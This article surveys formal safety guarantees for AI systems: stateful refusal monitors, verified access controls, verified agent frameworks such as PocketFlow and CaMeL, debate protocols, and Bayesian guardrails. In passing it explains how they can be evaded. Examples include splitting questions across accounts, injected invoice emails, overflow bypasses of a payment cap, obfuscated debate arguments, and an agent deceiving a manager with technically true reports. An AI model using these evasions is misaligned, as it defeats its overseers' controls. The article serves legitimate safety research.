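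The second model includes a case where the AI can help the defender by withholding some information. The players now lack facts instead of computing power, and the AI knows which of four equally likely situations they are in. In situations A and B only the defender's choice affects the result, and in C and D only the attacker's does. Without advice, each side wins half the time. If the AI always reveals the situation, the defender wins in A and B and the attacker wins in C and D, so each still wins half the time. If the AI reveals only A and B and sends the same message in both C and D, the defender always wins in A and B and wins half the time in C and D. Her chance of winning rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the attacker gets no useful information.

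Advice on treating a poisoning is roughly of this kind, since it does little for the poisoner. Other facts are equally useful to both sides. In another of the paper's examples, both players search for the same treasure, which is in one of two places, and split it if they both find it. Telling only the defender where it is raises her expected share from 1/2 to 3/4, but telling both players leaves it at 1/2. Even where partial disclosure helps, the best way to disclose can be very hard to compute.

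### Remembering the conversation

If the answer requested doesn't distinguish attackers from honest users, the context might. La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, prove that the current prompt alone is not enough. Suppose the same prompt can occur in an honest conversation, where the user needs an answer, and in a malicious one, where any answer completes something harmful. A model that sees only the prompt has to answer with the same probability in both. If it answers 5 percent of the time, it helps the attacker 5 percent of the time, and it can avoid this only by never answering the honest user. Showing the model the last thousand prompts doesn't solve the problem in general, because the prompt that distinguishes the two conversations may have come earlier.

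A running record of the whole interaction can limit the help an attacker gets. This record, which La Malfa and colleagues call a watchman, tracks whether answering the current prompt could lead to harm even if the model refused everything afterwards. If it could, the model refuses, and otherwise it answers. To see why this is safe, consider the last prompt the model answers. According to the record, that answer can't lead to harm if the model refuses everything afterwards, which it does.

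The proof assumes that a conversation consisting only of refusals is harmless, and that honest users never need an answer at a point where answering could lead to harm. The second assumption fails when a virologist and an attacker ask the same questions in the same order, because the AI can't tell them apart however much it remembers.

Where the assumptions hold, the record can be small. With 30 relevant pieces of information, it may have to distinguish about a billion combinations, but that takes only 30 bits. Checking a new prompt can take much more computation. If nothing is known about which combinations are dangerous, the system may have to test all billion of them. One test of the whole collection is enough if extra information never makes a collection less dangerous.

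The record can also be imperfect. If it misses a dangerous situation at most once in 10,000 times, the model fails in at most 1 percent of 100-turn conversations. This error rate has to hold in the worst case, because an attacker can search for the situations that the record misses. The record also has to carry over between an attacker's conversations. If an attacker spreads questions over several accounts, or over several companies' models, each system again has only part of the history.

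### Checking who is asking

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes sorting sensitive knowledge into categories and giving each one only to people with suitable credentials, such as a biosafety certificate. Forging a document such as a passport is harder than making up a story in a prompt. If a provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise refuse, honest users keep all the access they already had. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system requiring verification for every question about pathogens would affect only about 0.85 percent of queries.

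Mattsson and colleagues accept this as a way around their theorem, because the AI can then consider who is asking. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) still described access control for AI as an emerging area. By the end of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had programmes for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* extended vetted access to a biology model.

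Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three tiers:

| Tier | Who can apply | Approved users | Examples of permitted work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Individuals and organisations | No default limit for organisations | Analysing malware, responding to intrusions |
| Red Team | Organisations | Up to 75 | Authorised attacks on systems to test them |
| Specialized | Organisations, reviewed with the US government | Up to 25 | Authorised attacks on power grids and similar systems |

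For a verified specialist, the drawback of Glukhov's mechanism mostly disappears, because the provider can set t to 1 for that person and to 0 for everyone else. The provider then has to guarantee that restricted answers don't reach an attacker, instead of limiting what an attacker can learn from each answer. That guarantee depends on people and institutions.

The provider has to keep attackers from qualifying for access, but a credential shows someone's training or employer, not their plans. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases Anthropic found in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons development. Mattsson and colleagues write that an attacker will imitate an honest user for as long as the advice is worth the effort. Imitation may become easier as AI systems get better at faking documents and faces.

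Access also has to stay limited to the people who qualified. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts a Bloomberg report that members of a private online chat got into the restricted model on the day Anthropic announced it, partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. About 40 companies had official access, which probably meant thousands of people. If each person with access independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 0.25 percent with 25 people and 63 percent with 10,000.

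Anthropic reduces this risk by placing limits on users in the upper tiers and requiring organisations to replace access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived keys, even in the lowest tier.

A verified user can also pass answers on to others. Anthropic lets approved security firms use the model on a customer's behalf only if the customer never prompts it or sees its raw output. Anthropic also requires most participants to let it keep their data to check for misuse. OpenAI warns that it may know less about who is asking, and why, when people use its models through another company's platform.

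Finally, verification doesn't limit what attackers can learn from answers that remain open to everyone. Wybitul acknowledges that some harmful knowledge may break down into parts that are all needed for harmless work. If the provider leaves those parts open, an inferential adversary can collect them without credentials, so the provider still needs a limit on leakage for unverified users. If the provider restricts them, many more people have to prove who they are, including researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June, it told Axios that its safeguards might divert some legitimate security work away from the model (*Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*, 2026).

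Stronger checks can't protect answers that the provider has already given. A better hacker in 2030 may be able to steal an answer that an honest researcher saved in 2026.

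## Can proofs about the surrounding software hold whatever the AI does?

AI agents pay bills, edit files and run programs for their users. The model only produces text, and ordinary software reads that text and carries out the action. Nobody can yet prove much about a model with billions of weights, but engineers have been proving things about ordinary software for decades. If a proof about that software covers every action a model could request, it holds for any model, including a hostile one that nobody has built yet.

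### A payment tool with a cap

Suppose a company lets an agent pay bills of up to $500 a month in total. The payment tool keeps a running total, s, which starts at 0. When the agent requests a payment of a dollars, the tool follows two rules:

- If a is greater than 0 and s + a is at most 500, it sends the money and adds a to s.
- Otherwise, it refuses and leaves s unchanged.

The company wants to prove that the tool never sends more than $500 in a month. The cap holds at the start, when the tool has sent nothing. Now suppose it holds just before some request. If the tool refuses, the amount sent stays the same. If it pays, the new amount is s + a, which the tool has just checked is at most $500. The cap therefore still holds after the request, and by induction it holds after any number of requests.

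This argument does not depend on why the agent makes its requests. It holds for a well-behaved assistant and for a system planning a theft, however long that system has planned. The post-processing proof for differential privacy also covers everything an attacker could do, but it limits how much probabilities can change, whereas here no sequence of requests has any chance of exceeding the cap.

A programmer might forget to check that a is greater than 0. An agent could then request a payment of −$1,000. If the bank ignores the request but the tool still updates its total, s falls to −1,000 and the agent can send $1,500. Anyone trying to prove that the tool never sends more than $500 would get stuck on this case and find the bug. But if they had written the rule as "s never exceeds 500", the proof would succeed even though the company could lose $1,500, because that payment only raises s from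 −1,000 to 500.

### From the rule to the running code

Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, apply this reasoning to agentic frameworks, the software that connects models to tools. They limit the model to a fixed list of typed actions, such as "read the file at this path". They then describe the framework in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represent the AI as an unconstrained oracle, a procedure with no body. The proof checker can assume only that the oracle returns some action on the list, so it accepts a proof about the rest of the program only if the proof holds for every action on the list.

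The proof links two descriptions of the framework. An abstract one states the rule as simply as possible, and a concrete one follows the working code. For the payment tool, the abstract description might contain only the total sent, while the concrete one contains a list of payments with dates and payees. The two match when the total equals the sum of the list. To show that the concrete description refines the abstract one, Moon and Varshney prove three things:

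- Both descriptions start in matching states.
- Whatever the AI requests, each concrete step corresponds to an abstract step for the same request, and the states still match afterwards.
- If the abstract step obeys the rule, so does the concrete one.

They also prove that the abstract description never breaks the rule, so the concrete one can't either. A refused request counts as a step with no outside effect, so the theorem limits what the framework does as well as what it records.

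They tested the method on PocketFlow, a deliberately small framework, using an interface with four kinds of action. They proved that an agent can read files only inside its assigned folder, call only approved tools, and take no more than a set number of steps. Dafny checked each path through the program in 1.2 to 2.5 seconds and then translated the verified code into Python.

The theorem covers the concrete description, which leaves out timing, hardware faults and simultaneous requests. Two $300 payment requests that arrive at the same moment might both read s = 0 and both pass the check. The proof would still be correct, but it would apply only to a tool that handles one request at a time.

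The guarantee also requires that every outside effect the agent can cause go through the verified interface, an assumption Moon and Varshney call effect exclusivity. If the agent can also open a web browser, it can log in to the bank and bypass the payment tool. The guarantee weakens as the interface gets broader. Adding the browser to the list of actions would satisfy the assumption, but the proof would then guarantee little, because an agent can do almost anything with a browser.

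The trusted base is everything that must work as assumed for a proved guarantee to hold in the real system. For PocketFlow, it includes the rule itself, Dafny and its translator, the code that turns the model's text into a typed action, and the operating system and hardware underneath. The AI model is not part of it, so Moon and Varshney conclude that the guarantee doesn't weaken as models become more capable.

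The theorem holds whatever the AI does, but a more capable model is also better at finding flaws in the trusted base. Moon and Varshney mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux operating system that went unnoticed for nearly a decade. Claude models also broke into real systems during hacking exercises that were wrongly assumed to have no internet connection. A proof about the exercise's own tools would have stayed valid without preventing the break-ins. Moon and Varshney therefore recommend running a verified framework inside a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage when something below the framework fails.

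### When an attacker chooses a permitted action

A $500 cap on a payment tool still lets an attacker steal up to $500. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the plumber's latest invoice, and a thief has sent an email claiming that the plumber's bank details have changed. If the agent believes the email, the tool will send the money to the thief without exceeding the cap.

In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti and colleagues describe CaMeL, a system designed to defend against this kind of attack. One model sees the user's request but none of the emails, and writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the amount and account number, and pay. A second model reads the emails and fills in those two values, but it can't use any tools. Separate software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. Before each action, it checks a policy, such as allowing payments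 only to saved accounts unless the user confirms a new one. The thief's email can change the account number, but it can't add a step to the program, and the policy blocks the payment until the user approves it.

This protection makes the agent somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents that handle email, banking and similar work, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. Some tasks conflict with the design, such as when a user asks the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, because the first model can't plan the steps without reading the email. Someone also has to write the policies, and users who get too many confirmation requests may approve them without looking.

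CaMeL and containment verification have different threat models. CaMeL treats outside data as hostile and relies on the first model to plan what the user asked for. It can therefore allow a payment when the user requests it and block the same payment when an email does. Moon and Varshney treat the model itself as hostile, so their proof covers a model that tries to steal, but it can't distinguish a theft from a legitimate payment of the same size. CaMeL's guarantee also assumes that the software running the program has no bugs, which Debenedetti and colleagues did not prove. A developer could use both methods. If a dishonest plumber doubles the invoice, CaMeL may let the payment through, but the cap still limits the loss.

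### Models of the world

Both methods provide, in narrow cases, the kind of proof that Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues proposed in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). Their proposal has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect the world, including what is uncertain. A specification states precisely which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it doesn't.

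The world model for the payment tool is little more than a ledger, and nobody has to predict what a payee will do with the money. Proving that an agent's purchases never help anyone build a weapon would require a world model that covers chemistry, suppliers and strangers' plans. The size of a payment would help little, because a $40 purchase could be more dangerous than a $400 one.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds a £59 million programme along these lines called Safeguarded AI. Its researchers are designing languages for writing world models and specifications, along with proof certificates that a computer can check efficiently. According to ARIA's *Funded projects*, the programme now aims to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical computer systems and the physical systems they control. Several of its theoretical projects have closed and others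 continue. The current funding call is for cybersecurity. Software is a sensible place to start because engineers can describe the behaviour of a processor far more exactly than that of a city or a patient.

### AI now writes the proofs

Until recently, proofs about software took so much work that almost no one used them. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) puts the effort behind seL4, the verified core of an operating system, at about 20 person-years. seL4 has about 8,700 lines of code, so each person-year covered roughly 435 lines.

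Language models can now write most of such a proof. Readers don't have to trust the model, because a small program called a kernel checks every step and rejects any that don't follow. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) used this arrangement to verify working cryptographic code. Theorem, a company that builds AI for verification, translated a textbook's 1,276 formal statements from one proof language to another with about two person-days of effort. It estimates that the work would have taken 2.75 person-years by hand.

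*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes a much larger project by Anthropic and Theorem. They started from fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project maintains such tests for widely used open-source libraries. No fuzz test can try every input, since there are as many 16-byte inputs alone as there are 128-bit encryption keys. Anthropic and Theorem turned the tests' expected results into formal statements about every input, and Claude wrote the proofs.

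The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library, in 123 libraries. They show that for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed internal check, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The work took a few weeks. The proofs run to about 180 million lines, with about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 machine instructions, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

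Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that fuzz testing had missed. One bug in libexpat, a library for reading XML files, let certain inputs overflow a block of memory. Attackers often use such bugs to take over a program, and an AI agent could use one to escape from its framework. Proofs about these libraries can therefore support the assumptions that containment verification makes about the software below it.

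The guarantee has strict limits. The proofs treat each program as a single sequence of instructions with a fixed amount of memory, running on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors and link them to other code differently, so the proofs don't cover the copies they use. The proofs also don't rule out other kinds of bugs, so a library that never crashes could still return the wrong answer for every input. For some targets, Anthropic published specifications that it had been unable to prove.

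Other groups have started to make the models match real machines more closely. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete run of a program on an x86 processor. x86 is harder to model than RISC-V, and its standard C library, glibc, contains highly optimised code. One routine for comparing two pieces of text has 316 instructions and 45 jumps, against 14 instructions and four jumps in a RISC-V counterpart. The proof assumes a specific processor and no outside interference, and it does not rule out a crash before the main part of the program starts.

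In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the unmodified code behind the messaging app Signal, as compiled for ARM processors. These include forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys can't read earlier messages. Such proofs still depend on the strength of the underlying cryptography, so a flaw in its mathematics could expose messages even if the proofs are correct.

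### What the proof checker can't check

As proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty shifts to getting the model and the specification right. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, point out that a proof checker can't determine whether the mathematical model matches the real program or whether the specification expresses what people want. An AI system that writes the model, the specification and the proof can get the first two wrong without anyone noticing.

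The payment tool could fail in the first way. Suppose it stores amounts in cents as 32-bit numbers, which go up to 2,147,483,647 and then wrap around to a large negative value. After a payment of one cent, the agent requests 2,147,483,647 cents. The total becomes about minus two billion, which is below the cap, so the tool sends more than $21 million. A proof that treated the amounts as ordinary whole numbers would not reveal this.

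Language models make this kind of mistake when they describe real programs. In a test that Tolmach and Klaus recount, researchers asked Claude to write a model of how the database etcd keeps its copies in agreement. Claude essentially returned the model from the original paper on the general method. That model passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading language models, such descriptions scored nearly 100 percent for correct syntax but about 46 percent for agreement with the code.

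For the second question, they cite a test in which an AI system had to formalise a deliberately false step: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45. The system declared x to be a natural number, but no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Any statement can be proved from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

Moon and Varshney ran into a similar problem, because language models also wrote their specifications. They normally hid the framework's code from the model that wrote the safety rule, so that it couldn't just describe what the code already did. For comparison, they also let the model see the code. In one of their two test programs, the standard template had no field for the program's sensitive actions. The model that could see the code left the nearest field blank, so its rule applied to an empty record and was trivially satisfied. The specification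 still passed all three of their quality checks. The model that couldn't see the code used an existing field as a stand-in, so its rule did restrict something.

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that people should stop calling software "formally verified" and instead state which properties have been proved. When a proof took years, readers could assume that experts had chosen a property worth the effort. That assumption no longer holds when an AI system can prove a trivial property overnight. Keles also calls the trusted base of the new proofs "still huge", since it includes models of the processor and of Linux.

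Two weeks before Keles's post, Leip had argued that people need to check only the statements about each program, which are much shorter than the proofs, and the proof checker and processor model, which many projects can share. Verifying compiled code also means that the compiler doesn't have to be trusted, and it would expose the 32-bit error because the proof has to use the processor's own arithmetic. In the Signal project, about 6.5 million lines of proof rest on about 26,000 trusted lines. That is still about three times the length of seL4's code, and a mistake in the trusted lines could invalidate all the proofs that rest on them.

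Testing can find some of those mistakes. *who watches the watchers* describes 105 million fuzz-test runs on a compression program that AI agents had written and verified. The problems it reports were outside the verified code, in a part without a proof and in the support software of the proof language Lean. Developers can also prove that a model matches the program. category.xyz's *finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a rule for a blockchain, a shared public ledger, that accounts must always be able to pay their transaction fees. The team first proved the rule for a model and found a design flaw before anyone had written the code. It later proved that the relevant function in the real code was equivalent to the model.

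Leip's firm sells security services and Tolmach and Klaus's sells verification, so both sides have a commercial interest. Their positions are also compatible. For memory safety, one specification covers thousands of programs and many experts can review it, so making proofs easier to produce is a large gain. A rule written for a single agent doesn't get that kind of review, and whoever wrote it may not notice that it allows something they never intended.

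### Rules that software can check

Some rules are hard to specify even for experts with plenty of time. Moon and Varshney's method works only for rules about the requested action, its details, its modelled effects and the state of the system. The table shows the information software would need to enforce four possible rules.

| Rule | What the software needs to know |
|---|---|
| No transfer above the cap | The amount requested and the total already sent |
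| No reading outside the folder | The file's location |
| No false statement of the account balance | The ledger, if balances appear only in a fixed format |
| No deception | What a message means, what the AI knows, and what the reader will believe |

The third rule shows that a developer can specify some parts of honesty. The software can fill in the balance from the ledger instead of letting the AI write it. This works because the software already has the correct answer and the statement can take only one form.

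An AI can also deceive someone using only true statements. Suppose an agent splits a $400 bill into four payments to avoid a manager's review of payments over $100. It then reports that every payment this month was $100 or less. The report matches the ledger, but it would mislead a manager who doesn't know about the split, though not an accountant who had asked for it. A rule against deception would therefore have to depend on facts about the reader that the payment tool doesn't have.

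A developer could forbid all free text, but this would block most useful messages along with the deceptive ones. Alternatively, a second model could judge each message, and the developer could prove that the software never sends one the judge rejects. The judge would then be part of the trusted base, and an agent could deceive people just by finding a deceptive message that the judge wrongly accepts.

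## Can a guarantee cover an AI that is itself the stronger party?

Whoever judges an AI's messages may be less capable than the AI, but a weaker judge can sometimes still catch false claims. In an interactive proof, which computer scientists introduced in 1985, a checker with limited computing power questions a prover whose computing power may be unlimited. The checker can choose how small to make the probability of accepting a false claim.

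### A test with a secret coin

A graph is a set of dots with lines between some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the dots of one can turn it into the other. A renumbering that works proves that two graphs are isomorphic, but there is no equally simple evidence that no such renumbering exists. Even 20 dots can be renumbered in about 2.4 billion billion ways.

Suppose a prover claims that graphs G and H are not isomorphic. The checker flips a coin in private, takes G for heads or H for tails, renumbers its dots at random, then shows the prover the result and asks which graph it came from. If the claim is true, the scrambled graph matches only one of the two, so a prover with enough computing power always answers correctly. If the claim is false, scrambling G gives the same distribution of graphs as scrambling H, so the prover learns nothing about the coin and is right with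 probability at most 1/2. After 20 rounds with fresh coins, the checker accepts a false claim with probability at most 2⁻²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

As with the one-time pad, unlimited computing power does not help without the secret, which here is the result of the checker's coin flip. A prover who could see that result would pass every round.

In 1992 Adi Shamir completed a proof that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it takes an enormous amount of time. But the checker needs an exact mathematical description of the problem. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out that many AI tasks depend on things nobody can describe exactly, such as human judgement. For a long legal contract, the checker can only ask a person about one passage at a time. Chen and colleagues cite a proof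 by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no interactive proof covers every computation of this kind. If the result depends on every answer being right, the checker has to check them all.

### Two AIs and a human judge

In 2018 Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed adding a second AI, so that one AI defends an answer, the other attacks it, and a person judges which is right. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. The reviewing AI says that one function returns a wrong value. The coding AI traces the function and cites a library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the company runs a different version of the library. The judge can settle the dispute by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the code.

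The 2018 proof showed that such debates can cover the same large class of problems as interactive proofs, even when the answer depends on human judgements. But it assumes that the reviewer can always find the false step. This assumption is reasonable for a debater with unlimited computing power, but real AI systems have limited computing power.

A dishonest debater can exploit those limits. Suppose it claims that a 260-digit number is prime, when the number is the product of two 130-digit primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors up to the number's square root into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Its opponent knows that one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which without factoring the number. If the opponent guesses, the dishonest debater divides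 the chosen range into ten again, and so on for about 130 rounds. The opponent's chance of guessing right every time is about one in 10¹³⁰.

Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, it arose naturally in earlier experiments, without anyone having designed such arguments.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoided the problem by allowing only arguments that a debater can write out in full, in steps small enough for a person to judge, so that its opponent can check each one. The honest side then needs little more computing than it takes to solve the task, and the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the computation is. For example, a human rater might need to see only a few sentences of a contract. The guarantee also covers human judgements that vary at random,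 and the researchers checked the main theorem for that case in the proof language Lean.

Writing out the full argument takes a lot of work. If each claim rests on 99 others, an argument three levels deep ends in 970,299 small claims. The original form of debate was attractive because the debaters needed to explore only one path through such an argument.

### Betting on where the flaw is

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' 2025 protocol keeps the single path but no longer requires anyone to find the flaw. A prover breaks a claim into subclaims, and an estimator assigns each a probability. The prover must then pick one subclaim and bet that its probability is too high or too low. They continue with that subclaim, and a human judgement settles the last bet.

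In the example of the 260-digit number, the estimator can assign each of the ten ranges an equal chance of being the only one that contains a factor. Every claim of the form "this range has no factor" then gets a probability of 90 percent. A prover with no information about where the factor is can't profit on average by betting against that figure. If it bets that the probability is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time in ten, for an average of zero.

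A dishonest estimator can also treat an honest argument this way. If all ten claims are true and the conclusion needs every one of them, the estimator can give each claim a probability of 90 percent and the conclusion a probability of zero. The estimator is completely wrong about the conclusion but only slightly wrong about each claim, so the honest prover wins little from any single bet.

The protocol therefore works only for stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion changes with probability at most ρ · ε whenever each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε. If a conclusion needs all ten of its claims to be right, ρ is 10. If it needs only a majority of 99 papers and 66 support it, at least 17 of the 66 would have to be wrong to overturn it, so ρ is 66/17, or about 4.

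Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about an argument with d levels. An honest prover with a stable argument, who can answer every subclaim in it, wins at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever the estimator does. And for any prover, honest or not, some estimator can hold the prover's average winnings to

(share of questions answered correctly) ÷ ρ^(d+1), plus a small error.

Training the prover to win therefore pushes it towards correct answers. The second result doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument makes the method less useful but doesn't let a dishonest prover win.

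The theorem gives the weaker side only limited help. The estimator needs more computing power than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) for q subclaims. This term is 512 for three subclaims and about a billion for ten. The estimator's winning strategy also depends on the prover's, and the proof constructs it using the true answers, which a developer doesn't have, so in practice the developer has to find the strategy through training.

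The guarantee is also an average over questions. If training reduces the share of wrong answers to 0.5 percent, 5,000 answers out of a million could still be wrong, and a hostile prover would lie on the questions where wrong answers do the most damage.

In a July 2026 revision, Brown-Cohen and colleagues reported that the main theorem in an earlier version of their paper was wrong because of how they had defined stability. Three researchers who became co-authors found and fixed the error.

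### Catching errors by sampling

Those three researchers and Brown-Cohen then designed a simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee, described in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026). The second debater can either show that the prover's argument is too sensitive, in which case the prover loses, or pick a subclaim at random and continue the debate with that.

Suppose the prover says that 66 of 99 papers support a conclusion, but a majority don't. The prover must then have misreported at least 17 of the 66, so checking one of them at random finds a misreported paper with probability at least 17/66, or about one in four. For other kinds of argument, the second debater gives each subclaim a weight, so that any set of errors large enough to change the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. If the conclusion is wrong and the weights add up to ρ, picking a subclaim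 with probability proportional to its weight finds a false one with probability at least 1/ρ.

The prover must then defend the chosen subclaim in the same way, and after d levels a person judges one small claim. If the original answer was wrong, the prover loses with probability at least ρ^(−d). The table assumes three levels with the same kind of argument at each.

| What the prover claims at each level | Errors needed to overturn it | ρ | Runs for a 99% chance of catching a false answer |
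|---|---|---|---|
| All 99 papers agree, and a majority is enough | 50 | 2.0 | 34 |
| 66 of 99 agree, and a majority is enough | 17 | 3.9 | About 270 |
| 50 of 99 agree, and a majority is enough | 1 | 50 | About 576,000 |
| All 99 agree, and all are needed | 1 | 99 | About 4.5 million |

This guarantee holds for each question separately and against every prover strategy, however much computing power the prover has. The second debater doesn't need to know which subclaims are false, and the same sampling rule works against every prover. The dishonest claim about the 260-digit number no longer helps the prover, because that claim depends on all ten ranges being free of factors. If the rules cap ρ at 4, the prover loses immediately.

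Honest arguments that depend on every step also lose. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can avoid this if it can learn about human judgement only by asking questions. Any such protocol needs a number of judgements at least proportional to ρ^d. For mathematics, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could instead supply proofs that a computer checks, and debate only the claims that depend on fuzzier evidence.

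Chen and colleagues reach a similar result with a single AI. They argue that debate relies on two equally able AIs, one of which is truthful, and that this may be unrealistic. Their protocols cover computations whose result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. Suppose that fraction is 5 percent. If more than 5 percent of the answers the AI reports are false, checking 100 at random would miss every false answer less than 0.6 percent of the time. The AI must first send a checksum of its answers, which makes it hard to change them after learning which ones the checker will examine. Some of these protocols hold against an AI with unlimited computing power, and others depend on that power being limited.

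Experiments lag behind the theory. Li and colleagues cite three studies from 2023 and 2024 with some evidence that debate helps limited language models judge other models' output. They also mention large-scale training in mathematics in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. The three studies predate the 2025 and 2026 protocols, so they didn't test whether real arguments are stable enough for the theorems to be useful.

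### Trusting the most cautious plausible theory

A debate can establish whether a claim is right, but an operator may instead want to know whether an action is safe when nobody is sure how the world works. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, compare this to a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. If nobody knows which, the operator can use the estimate of the member who predicts the most harm, because the true risk can't be higher.

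Some theories fit the evidence much better than others, so a Bayesian learner gives each one a weight, updates the weights as data arrive and ignores theories that have become implausible. Suppose three theories have weights of 70, 25 and 5 percent, and predict that an action will cause harm with probabilities of 0.1, 1 and 40 percent. The weighted average is 2.3 percent. A guardrail based on the highest prediction would use 40 percent if the third theory still counts as plausible, and 1 percent if it doesn't.

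Bengio and colleagues rank the theories by weight and keep each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it. If α is less than δ times the weight that the true theory had at the start, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory kept.

The guarantee holds at all times and for all actions at once, so an agent can't get around it by searching for an unusual action. It doesn't require the data to be independent samples, which matters because an agent's choices affect the data it sees.

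If a share's price never rises on average, the chance that it ever reaches 20 times its starting value is at most 1 in 20, since otherwise buyers could expect a profit. In the proof, one divided by the true theory's weight behaves like such a price. So with probability at least 95 percent, the weight never falls below a twentieth of its starting value, and a small enough α keeps the true theory on the list.

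Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler version for independent samples. After enough data, the theory with the highest product of weight and predicted harm gives an upper bound on the true risk. The theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough.

Both results require the true theory to be among those considered, with a starting weight above zero. That weight also determines how cautious the guardrail has to be. If 1,024 theories start with equal weights and the operator accepts a 5 percent chance of failure, α has to be below about 1 in 20,000. The guardrail then has to take into account theories that the evidence has almost ruled out.

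In the experiment, an agent repeatedly chose among ten options, each described by ten yes-or-no features, and learned from the rewards which features were valuable. A reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion and ended the game, so the agent's goal conflicted with safety. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 choices, guardrails with a very small α prevented most explosions but rejected almost every action, so the agent earned little. With α close to 1, explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the weighted average, which has no such guarantee.

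Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the guardrail's estimate was at least as high as the true risk. With a large α it usually was, but mainly for the less dangerous actions. For actions with a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion, the estimate was usually too low. A guardrail can therefore look reliable on average but underestimate the risk of the most dangerous actions, unless α is small enough for the theorem to apply.

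### A predictor with no stake in the outcome

The guardrail needs a model that can estimate these probabilities, and that model could itself be dangerous, because it might learn to label harmful actions as safe. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that a certain kind of training would rarely produce such a model.

The proposed "Scientist AI" assigns probabilities to statements about the world. Its training data separate facts from claims, so a web page claiming the Earth is flat is recorded only as something its author wrote. The model is meant to explain why people say things instead of imitating them. Training moves its answers towards the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities an ideal reasoner would give after seeing the same data. Training must never reward a prediction for its effects, so developers can't, for example,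 prefer a version because users liked its answers or because things went well after its release.

Once in use, the system withholds an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the odds of a specified harm too much compared with giving no answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it would raise those odds by more than a chosen factor despite this guardrail. If that factor is ten and the odds would be one in a million without any answers, the limit allows them to rise to ten in a million. This is a kind of ratio bound, with a system that gives no answers as the reference.

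Theorem 5.26 bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

Pr[dangerous predictor] ≤ C_bad · R_shell.

Bengio and colleagues group predictors into bands by how far their answers are overall from the ideal ones, as measured by the training objective. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the predictors are random. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. If R_shell is one in a trillion and C_bad is 1,000, the probability is at most one in a billion. If C_bad is a trillion and R_shell is unchanged, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

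The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes that a limit C_bad exists. The guarantee then depends on whether the two factors are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice.

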